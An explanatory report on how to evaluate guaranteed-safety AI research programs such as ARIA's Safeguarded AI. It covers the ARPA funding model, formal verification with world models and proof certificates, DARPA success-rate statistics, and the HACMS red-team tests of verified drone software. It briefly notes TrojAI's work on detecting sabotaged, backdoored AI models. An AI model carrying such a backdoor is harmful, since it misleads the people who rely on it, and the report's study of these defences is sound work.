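# How to Judge Whether Guaranteed-Safety AI Research Programs Are Succeeding

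## What do guaranteed-safety research programs promise?

Guaranteed-safety research programs aim to produce mathematically checkable evidence that an AI system, or software made with AI, stays within stated limits. A prominent example is Safeguarded AI, a £59m program of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), due to end in late 2027. AI developers today rely mostly on tests. They ask a system a long list of questions, or have a red team (skilled people who try to make it misbehave) test it, and release it if little goes wrong. In *Safeguarded AI*, the document that set out ARIA's program, Dalrymple (2024) objects that such tests can reveal a fault but give little assurance that none remains, since nobody can try every input. A proof, by contrast, can cover infinitely many cases at once.

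Guaranteed-safety programs combine a research management style developed in the US military with a technical plan that computer scientists proposed in 2024.

### The ARPA model

The US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Congress added "Defense" to the name in 1972, and the agency has been called DARPA for most of the time since. It paid for the computer network that led to the internet and for early work on stealth aircraft. Other governments have copied its methods, hoping for similar results.

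Windham and Van Atta's *Introduction* (2019) to a book on DARPA describes how the agency works. About a hundred program managers, most on terms of three to five years, propose research programs in their own fields. A manager needs approval from only two layers of superiors, then chooses and supervises the research teams. A typical program has specific technical objectives, costs tens of millions of dollars and lasts three to five years. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Universities, companies and government laboratories do the work under contract, so a manager can end a project without having to find other work for agency scientists. Managers often pay several teams to try different approaches to the same goal, and they reallocate money as results come in.

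ARIA follows this pattern closely. Its program directors serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*. The UK government intended each director to lead a single program based on a personal scientific vision, with every project serving the program's overall aim.

DARPA and ARIA both expect some of their projects to fail. According to Windham and Van Atta, the prevailing view at DARPA is that an agency whose projects all succeeded would not be bold enough. ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* says of the people the agency funds, "Many will fail to meet their target". This is a reasonable policy for a funder of long shots, but it makes the funder hard to judge. If failure counts as a sign of boldness, it can't count against a program unless someone has stated beforehand what would. DARPA has a tool for this,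 a list of questions that managers still have to answer before a program starts. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote the list, and one question asks for the "midterm and final 'exams'" that will check for success.

DARPA usually stops at a prototype that proves a concept. Someone else, often a branch of the armed forces or a company, has to develop it into a product. This handover, called transition, can be slow. DARPA ran a seismic network for detecting Soviet nuclear tests for about twenty years before the Air Force took it over.

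### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the technical plan in what became its usual form. The plan starts from *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, with a computer checking the proof. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Programmers have long verified ordinary software this way, usually against specifications about inputs and outputs, such as a requirement that a program return any list it is given in alphabetical order.

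Judging whether an AI system's output is safe usually requires knowing its effects, such as whether a machine that follows an instruction will hurt someone. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. The specification sets limits on what may happen in that environment, and a *verifier* establishes that the AI system respects those limits, provided that the environment behaves as the model describes.

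Ideally, the verifier produces a *proof certificate*, which is evidence in a form that a small, simple program can check, regardless of who or what produced it. Similarly, finding the factors of a large number may take a computer years, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of code. People need to trust that code, but they don't need to trust or even understand the AI that searched for the proof. This matters a great deal to the plan because verification in 2024 required scarce and expensive specialists, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the specialists' work.

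"Guaranteed" covers assurances of different strengths. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative assurance, to level 10, which provides a proof short enough for a person to read. The paper counts only the top three levels as strong guarantees, but its definition of guaranteed safety also includes methods whose estimates become exact only with unlimited computing time.

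### A controller for a power grid

Dalrymple suggested balancing an electricity grid as one application for ARIA's program, and a simplified version with illustrative numbers shows how the parts fit together. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of alternating current a second. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. If it strays too far, equipment disconnects to prevent damage, and a blackout can follow. Suppose an AI controller decides once a second how much power a group of large batteries should take in or give out.

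The world model describes the state of the grid (frequency, battery charge, generation, demand) and how it changes from one second to the next. Its central rule might be

*f*(t+1) = *f*(t) + *k* × (supply − demand),

where *f* is the frequency and *k* is a constant that engineers can measure. Demand needs more care. Where good records exist, the model gives probabilities. Where they don't, as with a new fleet of electric cars, it gives only a range, and the proof has to hold for every value in the range. Engineers who know the grid then audit the whole model.

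The specification could require that whenever the frequency is between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz and the batteries are at least half full, the probability that the frequency leaves the 49.5 to 50.5 hertz band within the next hour is at most one in a million.

For the verifier, one option among those Dalrymple lists is a *barrier certificate*. This is a formula *B* that assigns every state of the grid a danger score of zero or more, and it must meet these conditions:

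- *B* is at most 0.000001 in every permitted starting state.
- *B* is at least 1 in every state outside the safe band.
- With the controller in charge, the average value of *B* one second later is never higher than its value now, whatever demand does within its permitted range.

The grid can leave the safe band only if its score rises from one millionth to 1. A score that never rises on average can grow a millionfold in at most one case in a million, so the probability of leaving the band is no greater than the starting score, and the specification holds. Finding a suitable *B* for a neural-network controller may take an enormous search, but checking a finished proof that *B* meets the conditions is routine. If the search fails, the controller may still be safe, but nobody has proved that it is.

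The resulting guarantee covers every permitted starting state and every pattern of demand that the model allows, including patterns that no tester would have thought of. But it covers only one hour, so a controller that emptied the batteries in the fifty-ninth minute would pass. It also covers only frequency, not cost or battery wear. The proof relies on a *trusted computing base*, the hardware, software and assumptions that it takes for granted, such as working sensors and chips that execute instructions correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

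Above all, the guarantee holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much this can weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the controller provably meets its specification for *n* steps, then it will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in ten million per second, which would be a very good model, the chance that the model fails at some point in an hour (3,600 seconds) can reach about 360 in a million, far more than the one in a million that the verifier proved. Over a year, the assured probability that the model holds throughout drops to about 4%. The evidence for *ε* has to come from measurement and experience, the same sources that testers use, because the proof provides none.

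As remedies, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that software compare the model's predictions with incoming data while the system runs, and that operators verify the system again at short intervals. A simpler backup with stronger guarantees must also be ready to take over, because nobody can simply switch off a grid controller.

A more basic objection is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least puts in writing. I find the second point stronger, because written assumptions are easier to challenge. But a model that accounts for all its uncertainty about a messy environment may yield a bound too loose to be useful, and their reply doesn't rule this out. The grid is a favorable case because its physics is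 well understood and data is plentiful. They concede that even the specification is hard to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

### Five meanings of success

Suppose a program pays for this controller and runs its full term. People could call it a success because it produced a theorem or tool, because a demonstration worked, because somebody adopted the result, because harm fell, or because experts changed their beliefs about what is possible. A program can achieve some of these outcomes without the others.

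The program might produce an excellent tool, such as a modeling language for grid engineers with a proof checker attached, but no working demonstration. For example, the search for *B* might take a day on a network with ten substations but centuries on one with a thousand.

A demonstration can also succeed without anyone adopting the controller. A grid operator already has a system that has been in service for decades, and the regulator may have no procedure for accepting a proof as evidence. It also matters where the demonstration took place. In his plan for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple asked the machine-learning teams for a result in simulation and gave a separate part of the program the task of getting a real organization to use the system.

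Adopting a verified system may not reduce harm. If most blackouts on this grid come from storms that bring down power lines, a verified battery controller will prevent few of them. The operator might even offset the added safety by keeping less power in reserve.

Beliefs can change at any point in this sequence. A demonstration that finds no buyer can persuade a company elsewhere to try the same method, and a clear failure can keep others from trying it. Van Atta, Windham and Bonvillian (2019), in *Lessons from DARPA's Experience*, suggest that changing minds about what is possible is perhaps the most important effect of DARPA's work. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026), its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, lists a shift in mindset alongside scientific breakthrough and benefit to society, and admits that it is harder to measure. It is also the easiest kind of success to fake,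 because a polished simulation can convince people of something false. A change of belief should therefore count in a program's favor only if the new belief is better founded than the old one.

Program documents often don't distinguish between these meanings. Dalrymple hoped for three technical demonstrations (a tool, a simulated controller and a real deployment) and, eventually, a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees is a viable path. Dalrymple wrote that success in any one of the demonstrations would make the program valuable. That is a defensible view of research, but it means two people can agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it succeeded.

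### Why judging is hard

The most obvious difficulty is time. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) warns in its evaluation strategy that the benefits of research can take years or decades to arrive. By then, the program's manager will have left, and the manager of the program that followed it probably will have too.

There are also few programs to compare. ARIA had 15 by March 2026, in fields as different as neuroscience and climate. DSIT adds that funders pick the most promising proposals, so there is no comparable group of unfunded ones, and that discoveries build on one another, so it is hard to credit any one source of funding.

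Programs also change their goals, as they are supposed to under the ARPA model. Safeguarded AI has shifted toward cybersecurity because AI progressed faster than its planners expected. Holding a program to its original goals penalizes sensible changes, but an evaluator who accepts every revised goal lets the program define success as whatever it has achieved.

Finally, much of the available information comes from the funders. According to Van Atta and colleagues, DARPA does not assess its research program after the fact. They defend this practice on the grounds that expert managers judge the work continuously and that its results are evidence enough. This may serve an agency deciding what to fund next, but it leaves outsiders with the successes that the agency chooses to describe. *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (Grove, 2026) cites a 2019 study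 by economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who found DARPA "very resistant to systematic evaluation". ARIA's founding law lets it avoid ministerial review for its first decade, which worries even George Freeman, a former science minister who backed the agency. ARIA answers that it is the most transparent research funder in Britain, and it does publish summaries of its funded projects. It has also begun to track new research communities, new capabilities and flows of capital as interim signs of progress, though communities and capital could grow around a program even if its central technical idea were failing.

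Guaranteed-safety programs have one advantage over most research. When a team publishes a proof certificate with its model and specification, skeptics can run the checker themselves instead of trusting the funder that the proof is valid. No such checker can show whether the work was adopted, prevented harm or changed anyone's mind.

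## How often do ARPA-style programs succeed?

Published success rates for DARPA's programs run from about 5% to 67%, mostly because people mean different things by success. The low figure is the share of programs that transformed a field, and the high figure is the share that got a product into military use or a major development project. Rates also depend on which programs evaluators include, how long after the start they check, and how hard they look.

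### Getting a result into use

The usual measure is how often programs achieve transition. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to measure this at DARPA. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers the 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, but it gives no transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed outcomes too inconsistently for GAO to calculate a reliable one. Such a rate would apparently also have left out programs that DARPA ended early, since GAO looked only at completed ones.

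DARPA and GAO disagreed about whether a program to keep algae and barnacles off ships' hulls had transitioned. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA recorded a transition because the work had gone on to further development, while GAO recorded none because the program had lost its funding. Both classifications are defensible. The Defense Department has no standard definition of a transition, so each of its agencies can write its own.

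GAO also studied ten programs, chosen at random, and identified four factors that had helped technologies transition:

- There was military or commercial demand for the technology.
- The program belonged to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest.
- The research teams worked closely with possible users or other partners.
- The program achieved clearly defined technical goals.

GAO considered demand and sustained interest the most important factors. Both were generally visible when a program started, so an outsider can look for them before results exist. GAO selected its cases at random, which makes this study stronger evidence than most writing about DARPA. But ten cases are too few to show how much each factor raises the odds of success. The analysts also reviewed the programs after they had finished, when it is easy to conclude that a technology that found a buyer had been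 in demand all along.

Demand can also come from someone other than the people who will use the technology. In the early 1960s DARPA probably spent less than $1 million to show that a lighter rifle with smaller ammunition would serve soldiers better. The Army's chief of staff preferred the heavier M-14. In 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, stopped production of the M-14 and spent its budget on the lighter rifle, which became the M-16. Without McNamara, the Army might not have adopted the rifle, even though the demonstration had succeeded.

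The rifle is one of 124 products in *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), the most thorough count of DARPA's transitions. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a policy research organization near Washington, produced it under a contract from DARPA. The institute decided that no single number was enough to judge the agency, so it considered how many products reached the armed forces, what share of programs produced one, how good the products were, and what other duties and circumstances affected the results. It concluded that DARPA's record was "impressive" but acknowledged that this judgment was partly subjective.

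The 124 unclassified products span forty years, or about three a year. (The study gives 1.6 a year, which doesn't match its own count.) About 50 of the products date from the 1990s. To qualify, a product had to be in service or part of a major development program, and DARPA's role in it had to be substantial. The institute did not try to divide the credit between DARPA and the other contributing organizations.

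Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes. The institute could count both for only two groups of programs. One was the Technology Reinvestment Project, a DARPA effort of the 1990s to bring military and commercial industry closer together, for which an earlier study had projected a success rate of 33%. The other was the 18 programs that DARPA started in fiscal year 1991. The institute followed each of these until it transitioned, it failed or the study ended with it still in development. Twelve transitioned, which gives the rate of 67%.

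This is the best figure available for DARPA, because the institute picked the programs by their starting date and not by their fame, but it is a weak basis for predicting how other programs will do. With only 18 programs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 84%, even if 1991 was a typical year. It may have been atypical, because half of the programs were of two kinds that seem to transition more easily. Five were mainly meant to put a technology into use, and four were run with groups of companies that shared the cost. Seven of these nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine.

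How thoroughly the institute searched made an even larger difference. Before studying the 1991 programs individually, it had compiled a list of the decade's transitions from documents and interviews. That list included only half of the twelve successes the institute later found, and would have given the same 18 programs a success rate of 33%. Someone who judges a more recent program from published records may therefore miss as many successes as they find.

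To decide whether 67% was good, the institute used a study of commercial product development by Stevens and Burley (1997). In their data, about one in 3,000 raw ideas became a commercial success, compared with 11% of significant development projects, 25% of major ones and 59% of products that reached launch. The institute placed DARPA's programs between significant and major developments and concluded that a rate of 18% to 25% would have been normal. The comparison favors DARPA because a product can enter military service without earning back its cost. The commercial data is more useful for showing how much the success rate depends on when counting starts. According to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (2019), DARPA often pays for small preliminary studies before it commits to a program, so ideas that fail at that stage are not counted.

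Other parts of the Defense Department report similar or higher rates for technology that is closer to use. GAO reviewed the department's programs for moving technology out of the laboratory, which reported an average transition rate of more than 70%. But about a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for more development, and most of the programs stopped tracking a technology once they had handed it over. Separately, GAO checked 44 completed projects of the Rapid Innovation Program, which funds nearly finished technology that the armed forces might adopt quickly, and found that half had transitioned. This work is much less speculative than DARPA's, so a research program that reported a rate of 70% or more might not have attempted anything difficult.

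DARPA's rates may also be too high a standard for agencies without a military buyer. About 60% of the products that transitioned in the 1990s went straight from DARPA into military purchasing. Another 30% went through companies that invested their own money first, and 10% went through military laboratories. ARIA has no equivalent of the direct route because, as former science minister George Freeman told Grove, it has no defense procurement budget behind it. Its programs have to find companies, regulators or public bodies that want the results, and most of these have no duty to take an interest.

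Transition is also a low bar. The Potomac Institute listed Ada, a programming language that the Defense Department commissioned for its software, among DARPA's successful large developments, "even though many view Ada as a very bad idea". A transition can take far more money than the research behind it. DARPA spent nearly $200m over more than 15 years on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at temperatures relatively easy to reach. Early development took only 10% to 20% of that, and the rest paid for testing whether the materials would fit and work in particular devices. If a program ends with a successful laboratory result, someone else may have to pay for most of the work needed to put it to use.

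### Transforming a field

Other estimates of DARPA's success rate are much lower. A well-known one comes from Benjamin Reinhardt's essay "Why does DARPA work?", which the economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted in *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020). Reinhardt wrote that only 5 to 10 of every 100 programs produce transformative research and that DARPA ends only 10% of projects early. The passage cites no source for either number, and it doesn't define "transformative" or identify the programs and period the estimate covers. Without these details, the estimate is an informed person's impression and shouldn't serve as a base rate.

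The Potomac Institute's ratings offer a rough check. The institute sorted transitioned products into three levels of impact, and called a product "disruptive" if it had dramatically changed how a branch of the armed forces operates. Only six qualified in forty years:

- stealth aircraft
- the internet
- the computer workstation
- large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically
- SIMNET, a network of linked battle simulators
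- ATACMS, a long-range artillery missile

These six make up about 5% of the rated products. This is not directly comparable with Reinhardt's similar estimate, which covers all programs rather than only products that transitioned. If between one third and two thirds of programs lead to a transition, and each of those yields one product, only about 2% to 3% of programs would have a disruptive result. Reinhardt may have had a lower threshold in mind, and a small change in the threshold can change the share greatly. Including the institute's middle level, "very significant", which required widespread or important use, raises the share of transitioned products from 5% to 70%.

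The scale also has no rating for unimportant products. Its lowest level is "significant", which a product earned simply by transitioning, however little anyone used it. The institute chose the ratings itself and said it would have liked more opinions on them.

None of the 50 products from the 1990s counted as disruptive. The institute suggested that recognizing a disruptive product might take more time, and named tiny mechanical devices on chips and very small satellites as candidates. Both have since become large industries, so the institute found none at least partly because it looked too soon. But it also considered another explanation, that DARPA had shifted toward nearer-term work. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had complained in 1999 that the agency had too few high-risk, high-payoff programs.

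The programs of 1991 fit that explanation. Their transition rate was high, at 67%, but their successes averaged only 1.33 for impact on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.52 for the 1990s as a whole and 1.7 for DARPA's entire history. The institute thought these programs might have been less risky than usual. Twelve products is a small sample, and newer products have had less time to make an impact. Still, a funder under pressure to raise its transition rate can easily do so by choosing safer projects.

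Defenders of the ARPA model answer that one great success can make up for many failures, so programs shouldn't be judged by their average. Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, has said that a single breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT or the weight-loss drug Ozempic would justify the whole investment. This reasoning is sound for a portfolio, but it makes an agency nearly impossible to judge from its early results. If each of ARIA's 15 programs had an independent 5% chance of a transformative result, the lower end of Reinhardt's range, the chance that none would produce one would be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. At 10% each, it would still be about 21%.

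A good agency could therefore easily produce nothing transformative in its first 15 programs, and a worse one could produce a success by luck. Telling an agency with a 5% success rate from one with a 10% rate, by the usual statistical standards, would take more than 400 programs from each. Fuchs (2019), who studies innovation policy at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly concludes that politicians have to decide whether to keep funding one-in-a-thousand ideas before anyone can measure how often such ideas succeed.

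The argument is weaker when applied to a single program. Stealth aircraft may justify DARPA's budget, but they don't make an unrelated program from the same years a success. To judge whether one guaranteed-safety program worked, an evaluator has to look at what that program did.

### Attracting private money

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which applies the DARPA model to energy technology, depends on private companies to bring its results to market, so it has used a different sign of success: whether investors fund the technologies it supports. Steven Chu, who set up the agency as US energy secretary, told Grove that this was the only sign of success it could point to in its early years. Chu said private money followed ARPA-E's own within months. This private investment totalled $1.8bn between 2009 and 2016, and Chu credits this record with helping the agency survive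 when President Trump tried to eliminate its budget in 2017.

Follow-on investment arrives years before a technology reaches the market, and investors lose money if they are wrong. But the $1.8bn total doesn't show what share of projects succeeded, because a few companies could account for most of it while most projects attracted nothing. The total also doesn't show how much investors would have spent anyway, which requires a comparison with similar firms that ARPA-E didn't fund.

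Chu recalled that venture capitalists started coming to ARPA-E's conferences because they were not well equipped to evaluate the technology and valued the judgment of the agency's scientists. If so, this also weakens their investments as evidence, because they partly reflect ARPA-E's opinion of its projects and don't independently confirm it. The same problem could arise in guaranteed-safety research, where few investors can tell a useful proof from an impressive but irrelevant one.

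ARPA-E also reviewed its projects every quarter and withdrew funding from those that were not working. This is probably good management, but it makes any success rate harder to interpret. Suppose an agency starts 100 projects, ends 40 of them early and sees 30 of the other 60 succeed. It can report a success rate of 50% for completed projects or 30% for all the projects it started. Both are correct, but only the 30% rate describes a new project's chances of success.

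ARIA has also begun to publish counts. By February 2026, its programs had led to 15 new companies, and nine other companies had opened a British headquarters after dealing with the agency. These numbers show that ARIA is attracting entrepreneurs. Like ARPA-E's total, they don't show how many projects led to nothing, and a company can open an office long before it has a technology that works.

### Has DARPA avoided evaluation?

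Grove quoted the complaint in Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney's *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that DARPA resists systematic evaluation. The paper adds that this resistance makes it hard to compare DARPA with funders that work differently. Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham who writes about research policy, put it more strongly, telling Grove that DARPA "has refused to be audited".

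Kealey overstates the case. GAO did review DARPA's programs, and DARPA itself paid for the Potomac study. But the Defense Department refused most of the changes GAO recommended. GAO had recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its regular program reviews, give its managers more training in transition, and publish more technical data from finished programs. The department partly agreed with the first two recommendations and rejected the third. By 2018 DARPA had no plans to act on the first two either, and GAO closed all three as "not implemented".

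The department responded that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a program's life, and that training worked best when it fitted each program's needs. It also said that an office within DARPA recorded the final transition status of every program. DARPA therefore has a list of how its programs turned out, but GAO found the classifications inconsistent, and outsiders can't check them. GAO also concluded that DARPA treats transition as a secondary priority, while Stephen Welby, a senior Pentagon official, called it a "key focus" in comments that Nextgov reported.

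A better defense is that the usual measures of innovation don't suit DARPA's goals. Fuchs makes this point about one of those goals, preventing technological surprise, and Azoulay and colleagues concede that counts of patents, citations and start-ups can't capture what DARPA does for the military. This is a good reason not to rank DARPA by a single number, but it doesn't explain why the agency couldn't publish a complete list of its programs, with each one's original goals and what became of it. Others could then apply their own definitions of success.

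DARPA may keep poor records partly out of fear that the numbers would be misused. The Potomac Institute remarked that there might be "method in this madness," because Congress had misread such numbers before and often expected more than history supports. Some results are also simply forgotten, because program managers leave after a few years and companies that turn DARPA's research into products often don't mention where it came from. The missing records include successes as well as failures, so the gaps don't always make the agency look better.

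The record outsiders see is much less balanced. Cheney and Van Atta, who studied how nine DARPA programs began, warn that the agency publicizes its successes more than its failures. Once it has released information about a program, managers talk about it more freely and journalists write about it more. They drew their nine cases partly from people they knew and programs others had already described, and several interviewees called their own program atypical. They therefore decline to generalize to DARPA as a whole, although many admirers of the ARPA model have done so.

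Famous failures can mislead too, because people remember them for being strange or spectacular. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) describes research into telepathy for spying, a "mechanical elephant" for carrying loads through the jungles of Vietnam, a hypersonic vehicle that was lost nine minutes into a planned thirty-minute flight in 2011, and a rocket-launch contest that ended in 2020 without a winner. The more common failure is probably a program that met some of its technical goals and then found nobody who wanted the result. Some programs also end for reasons that have little to do with their technology. In 2003 Congress restricted Total Information Awareness, a program to search large databases for signs of terrorism, after critics objected that it threatened privacy.

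Studying successes alone also makes it hard to learn what causes them. The Potomac Institute found that nearly 90% of the successful products of the 1990s had at least a prototype tested in realistic conditions before they left DARPA, but it had no comparable figures for the failures. If 90% of the failures had also reached that stage, prototypes would not explain the successes. The large literature of advice on running an ARPA is also of limited help. Russell (2023) reviewed its recommendations and found them insightful but paradoxical and difficult to apply. For example, one is to avoid abandoning good ideas too soon, and another is to kill lots of ideas early.

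### The figures compared

The table lists the available figures by definition of success. Only the 67% figure comes from following a complete set of DARPA programs from their start, and it covers a single year.

| Source | What counts as success | Sample | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, review of DARPA | Transition to users | 150 programs completed in 2010–14 | No reliable rate | Inconsistent DARPA records; completed programs only |
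| Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 1991 programs | Product in service or in a major development program | 18 programs | 67% | Small sample from one year; DARPA paid for the study |
| Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, Technology Reinvestment Project | Transition | The project's portfolio | 33% | A projection, not a count |
| Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, impact ratings | Product dramatically changed how a military service operates | About 125 transitioned products over forty years | 5% | Subjective ratings; leaves out programs that failed; too soon to judge recent products |
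| Reinhardt, quoted by Marginal Revolution | "Transformative research", undefined | Not stated | 5–10% | No source in the quoted passage |
| GAO, Defense Department transition programs | Handover to a user or another organization | Projects of several programs | Over 70% | Self-report; little tracking after handover |
| GAO, Rapid Innovation Program | Transition to military users | 44 completed projects | 50% | Short follow-up; technology already close to use |
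| ARPA-E total, reported by Grove | Private investment after ARPA-E funding | Investment in 2009–16 | $1.8bn; no rate | A few large deals may dominate; investors relied on ARPA-E's judgment |

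## What did earlier programs on provably secure software and trustworthy AI achieve?

Earlier programs obtained strong guarantees for small pieces of software with precise specifications, but much weaker results for AI systems that learn from data. The clearest success is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA program that ended in 2017. After its researchers rebuilt the software of a drone and a helicopter, professional hackers who had once taken control of them could no longer do so. TrojAI, a later program on sabotaged AI models, developed methods for detecting some kinds of sabotage but did not produce a workable defense for large language models.

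These programs form a *reference class* for Safeguarded AI, a set of past cases to compare it with. They resemble Safeguarded AI more closely than DARPA's programs in general do, but there are very few of them.

### The proofs that HACMS built on

Two research teams had verified useful software before HACMS began. In *The HACMS program* (2017), Fisher, Launchbury and Richards call those teams' work crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. All three managed the program for DARPA, and Kathleen Fisher, who started it, is now ARIA's chief executive.

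One of the teams, in Australia, wrote seL4, a *microkernel*. This is the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program may use. In 2009 the team finished proving that the kernel's code behaves only in ways its specification allows. Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute Inria, led the work on CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a programmer's code into processor instructions, and Leroy proved that CompCert's translation preserves what the program does.

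Both projects took years. ARIA puts the effort behind seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. *Proof Statistics*, by seL4's developers at Trustworthy Systems, gives about 25 person-years, including design, research and new tools. The developers thought they could do it again in fewer than ten. About 1,800 of the 9,300 lines are start-up and assembly code that the 2009 proof did not cover.

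Leroy (2018) reports in *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools* that CompCert took six person-years and 100,000 lines. In his breakdown, only a little over half of those lines are proof scripts and another 15% are the compiler itself, although ARIA describes all of them as proof.

Fisher and colleagues collected figures for other verified systems, some of which appear below. Their CompCert figures are for an earlier, smaller version, and their seL4 figures exclude work on general tools.

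| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 | About 10% slower than a similar kernel at passing messages |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 (code and proof together) | | 3 | Output 7–12% slower than a standard compiler's at moderate settings |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 | Less than 2× slowdown on most tests |
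| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 | Faster than Google's equivalent |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 (code and proof together) | | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

Formal verification found 144 of the 160 bugs that the seL4 team counted in its C code. Testing and early use had already revealed the other 16. This comparison somewhat overstates verification's advantage, because the team had not tried to find every bug by testing first.

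John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, and his colleagues put CompCert through a more independent test. They generated random programs to look for faults in C compilers, and reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part that Leroy had not yet verified and in the hardware description that the proof assumed was correct. In six years of processor time, they found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

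### Why few developers used proofs

Verified software was expensive compared with ordinary software. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, puts the kernel's cost at just under $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools. That was two to three times the cost of a similar kernel without a proof. However, a proof could be good value for software that must pass a demanding security certification. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for such a certification, which it says provides less assurance than a proof.

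Most software never goes through that kind of certification, so most developers would compare a proof with the cheaper alternative. At 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, a program of 100,000 lines, about the size of the drone software in HACMS, would take roughly 290 person-years. ARIA expects AI to greatly reduce this effort.

A shortage of experts, as well as cost, was an obstacle. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide were experts in formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind these proofs. Verified products also tended to arrive later and with fewer features, which could lose a company customers, whereas it would rarely have to pay for the damage its insecure software caused. Nobody could predict with much confidence how much money a proof would save, because the cost of a future attack depends on what attackers choose to do.

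The methods that did spread took less effort and proved less. Facebook built a tool, INFER, that could check a programmer's change in under ten minutes, fast enough to run on every change before it was accepted into the company's apps, but it could rule out only a couple of common kinds of error. Treating the adoption of "formal methods" as a single trend therefore overstates how many people use full proofs of correctness.

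### What HACMS demonstrated

HACMS aimed to build vehicle software without the programming errors that hackers usually exploit. It ran in three phases of 18 months. The aircraft team had $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. The team developed its methods on a small commercial quadcopter, then transferred them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots. Other researchers worked on ground vehicles.

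DARPA measured security before the researchers changed anything. It gave a red team six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and the team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team took control of the quadcopter in flight. It could also have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by seL4's developers.

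In the first phase the researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in a new language that prevents memory errors. Such errors let an attacker send a message that overflows the space reserved for it and overwrites the program's own data. The team also proved that the quadcopter would discard malformed messages and those without the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message. The rebuilt quadcopter lacked some of the original's features, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation functions. The red team had another six weeks with full access to the code and failed to break in by radio.

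Replacing nearly all of a vehicle's software is rarely practical, so the second phase tried something more realistic. The team left a camera application and the Linux operating system unverified, and used seL4 to confine them to one compartment of the computer. The argument for why this protects the vehicle is short:

- Only one component holds the encryption keys, and only that component can pass commands to the computer that flies the vehicle.
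- It passes on a command only if the command carries valid credentials from the ground station.
- The camera's compartment can send messages to that component but cannot read or change its memory, because seL4 prevents it.
- A hacker who controls the camera can therefore send false pictures, but cannot steal the keys or issue commands.

This design keeps the work of proof manageable. The seL4 proof is long, but the kernel's developers had already written it, and anyone can reuse it on another vehicle. The remaining argument depends on one small component rather than the millions of lines of code in Linux.

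To test the design, DARPA again gave the red team six weeks to break in from outside. When those attempts failed, DARPA gave the team complete control of the camera's compartment, but they found no way out. During one flight they destroyed the camera application, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not verification experts, rebuilt the Little Bird using the same approach, and it flew 18 months ahead of schedule. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

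The program's last major test took place in February 2017. The Little Bird flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack disabled some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

This evidence is unusually strong for a research demonstration. The same red team attacked the vehicles before and after the change, with access to the source code, and got very different results. A program that let its own researchers choose the attacks, or that tested only the finished system, would have produced much weaker evidence. However, DARPA hired the red team, and nearly all the detailed accounts come from people who managed or worked on HACMS.

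### What HACMS did not prove

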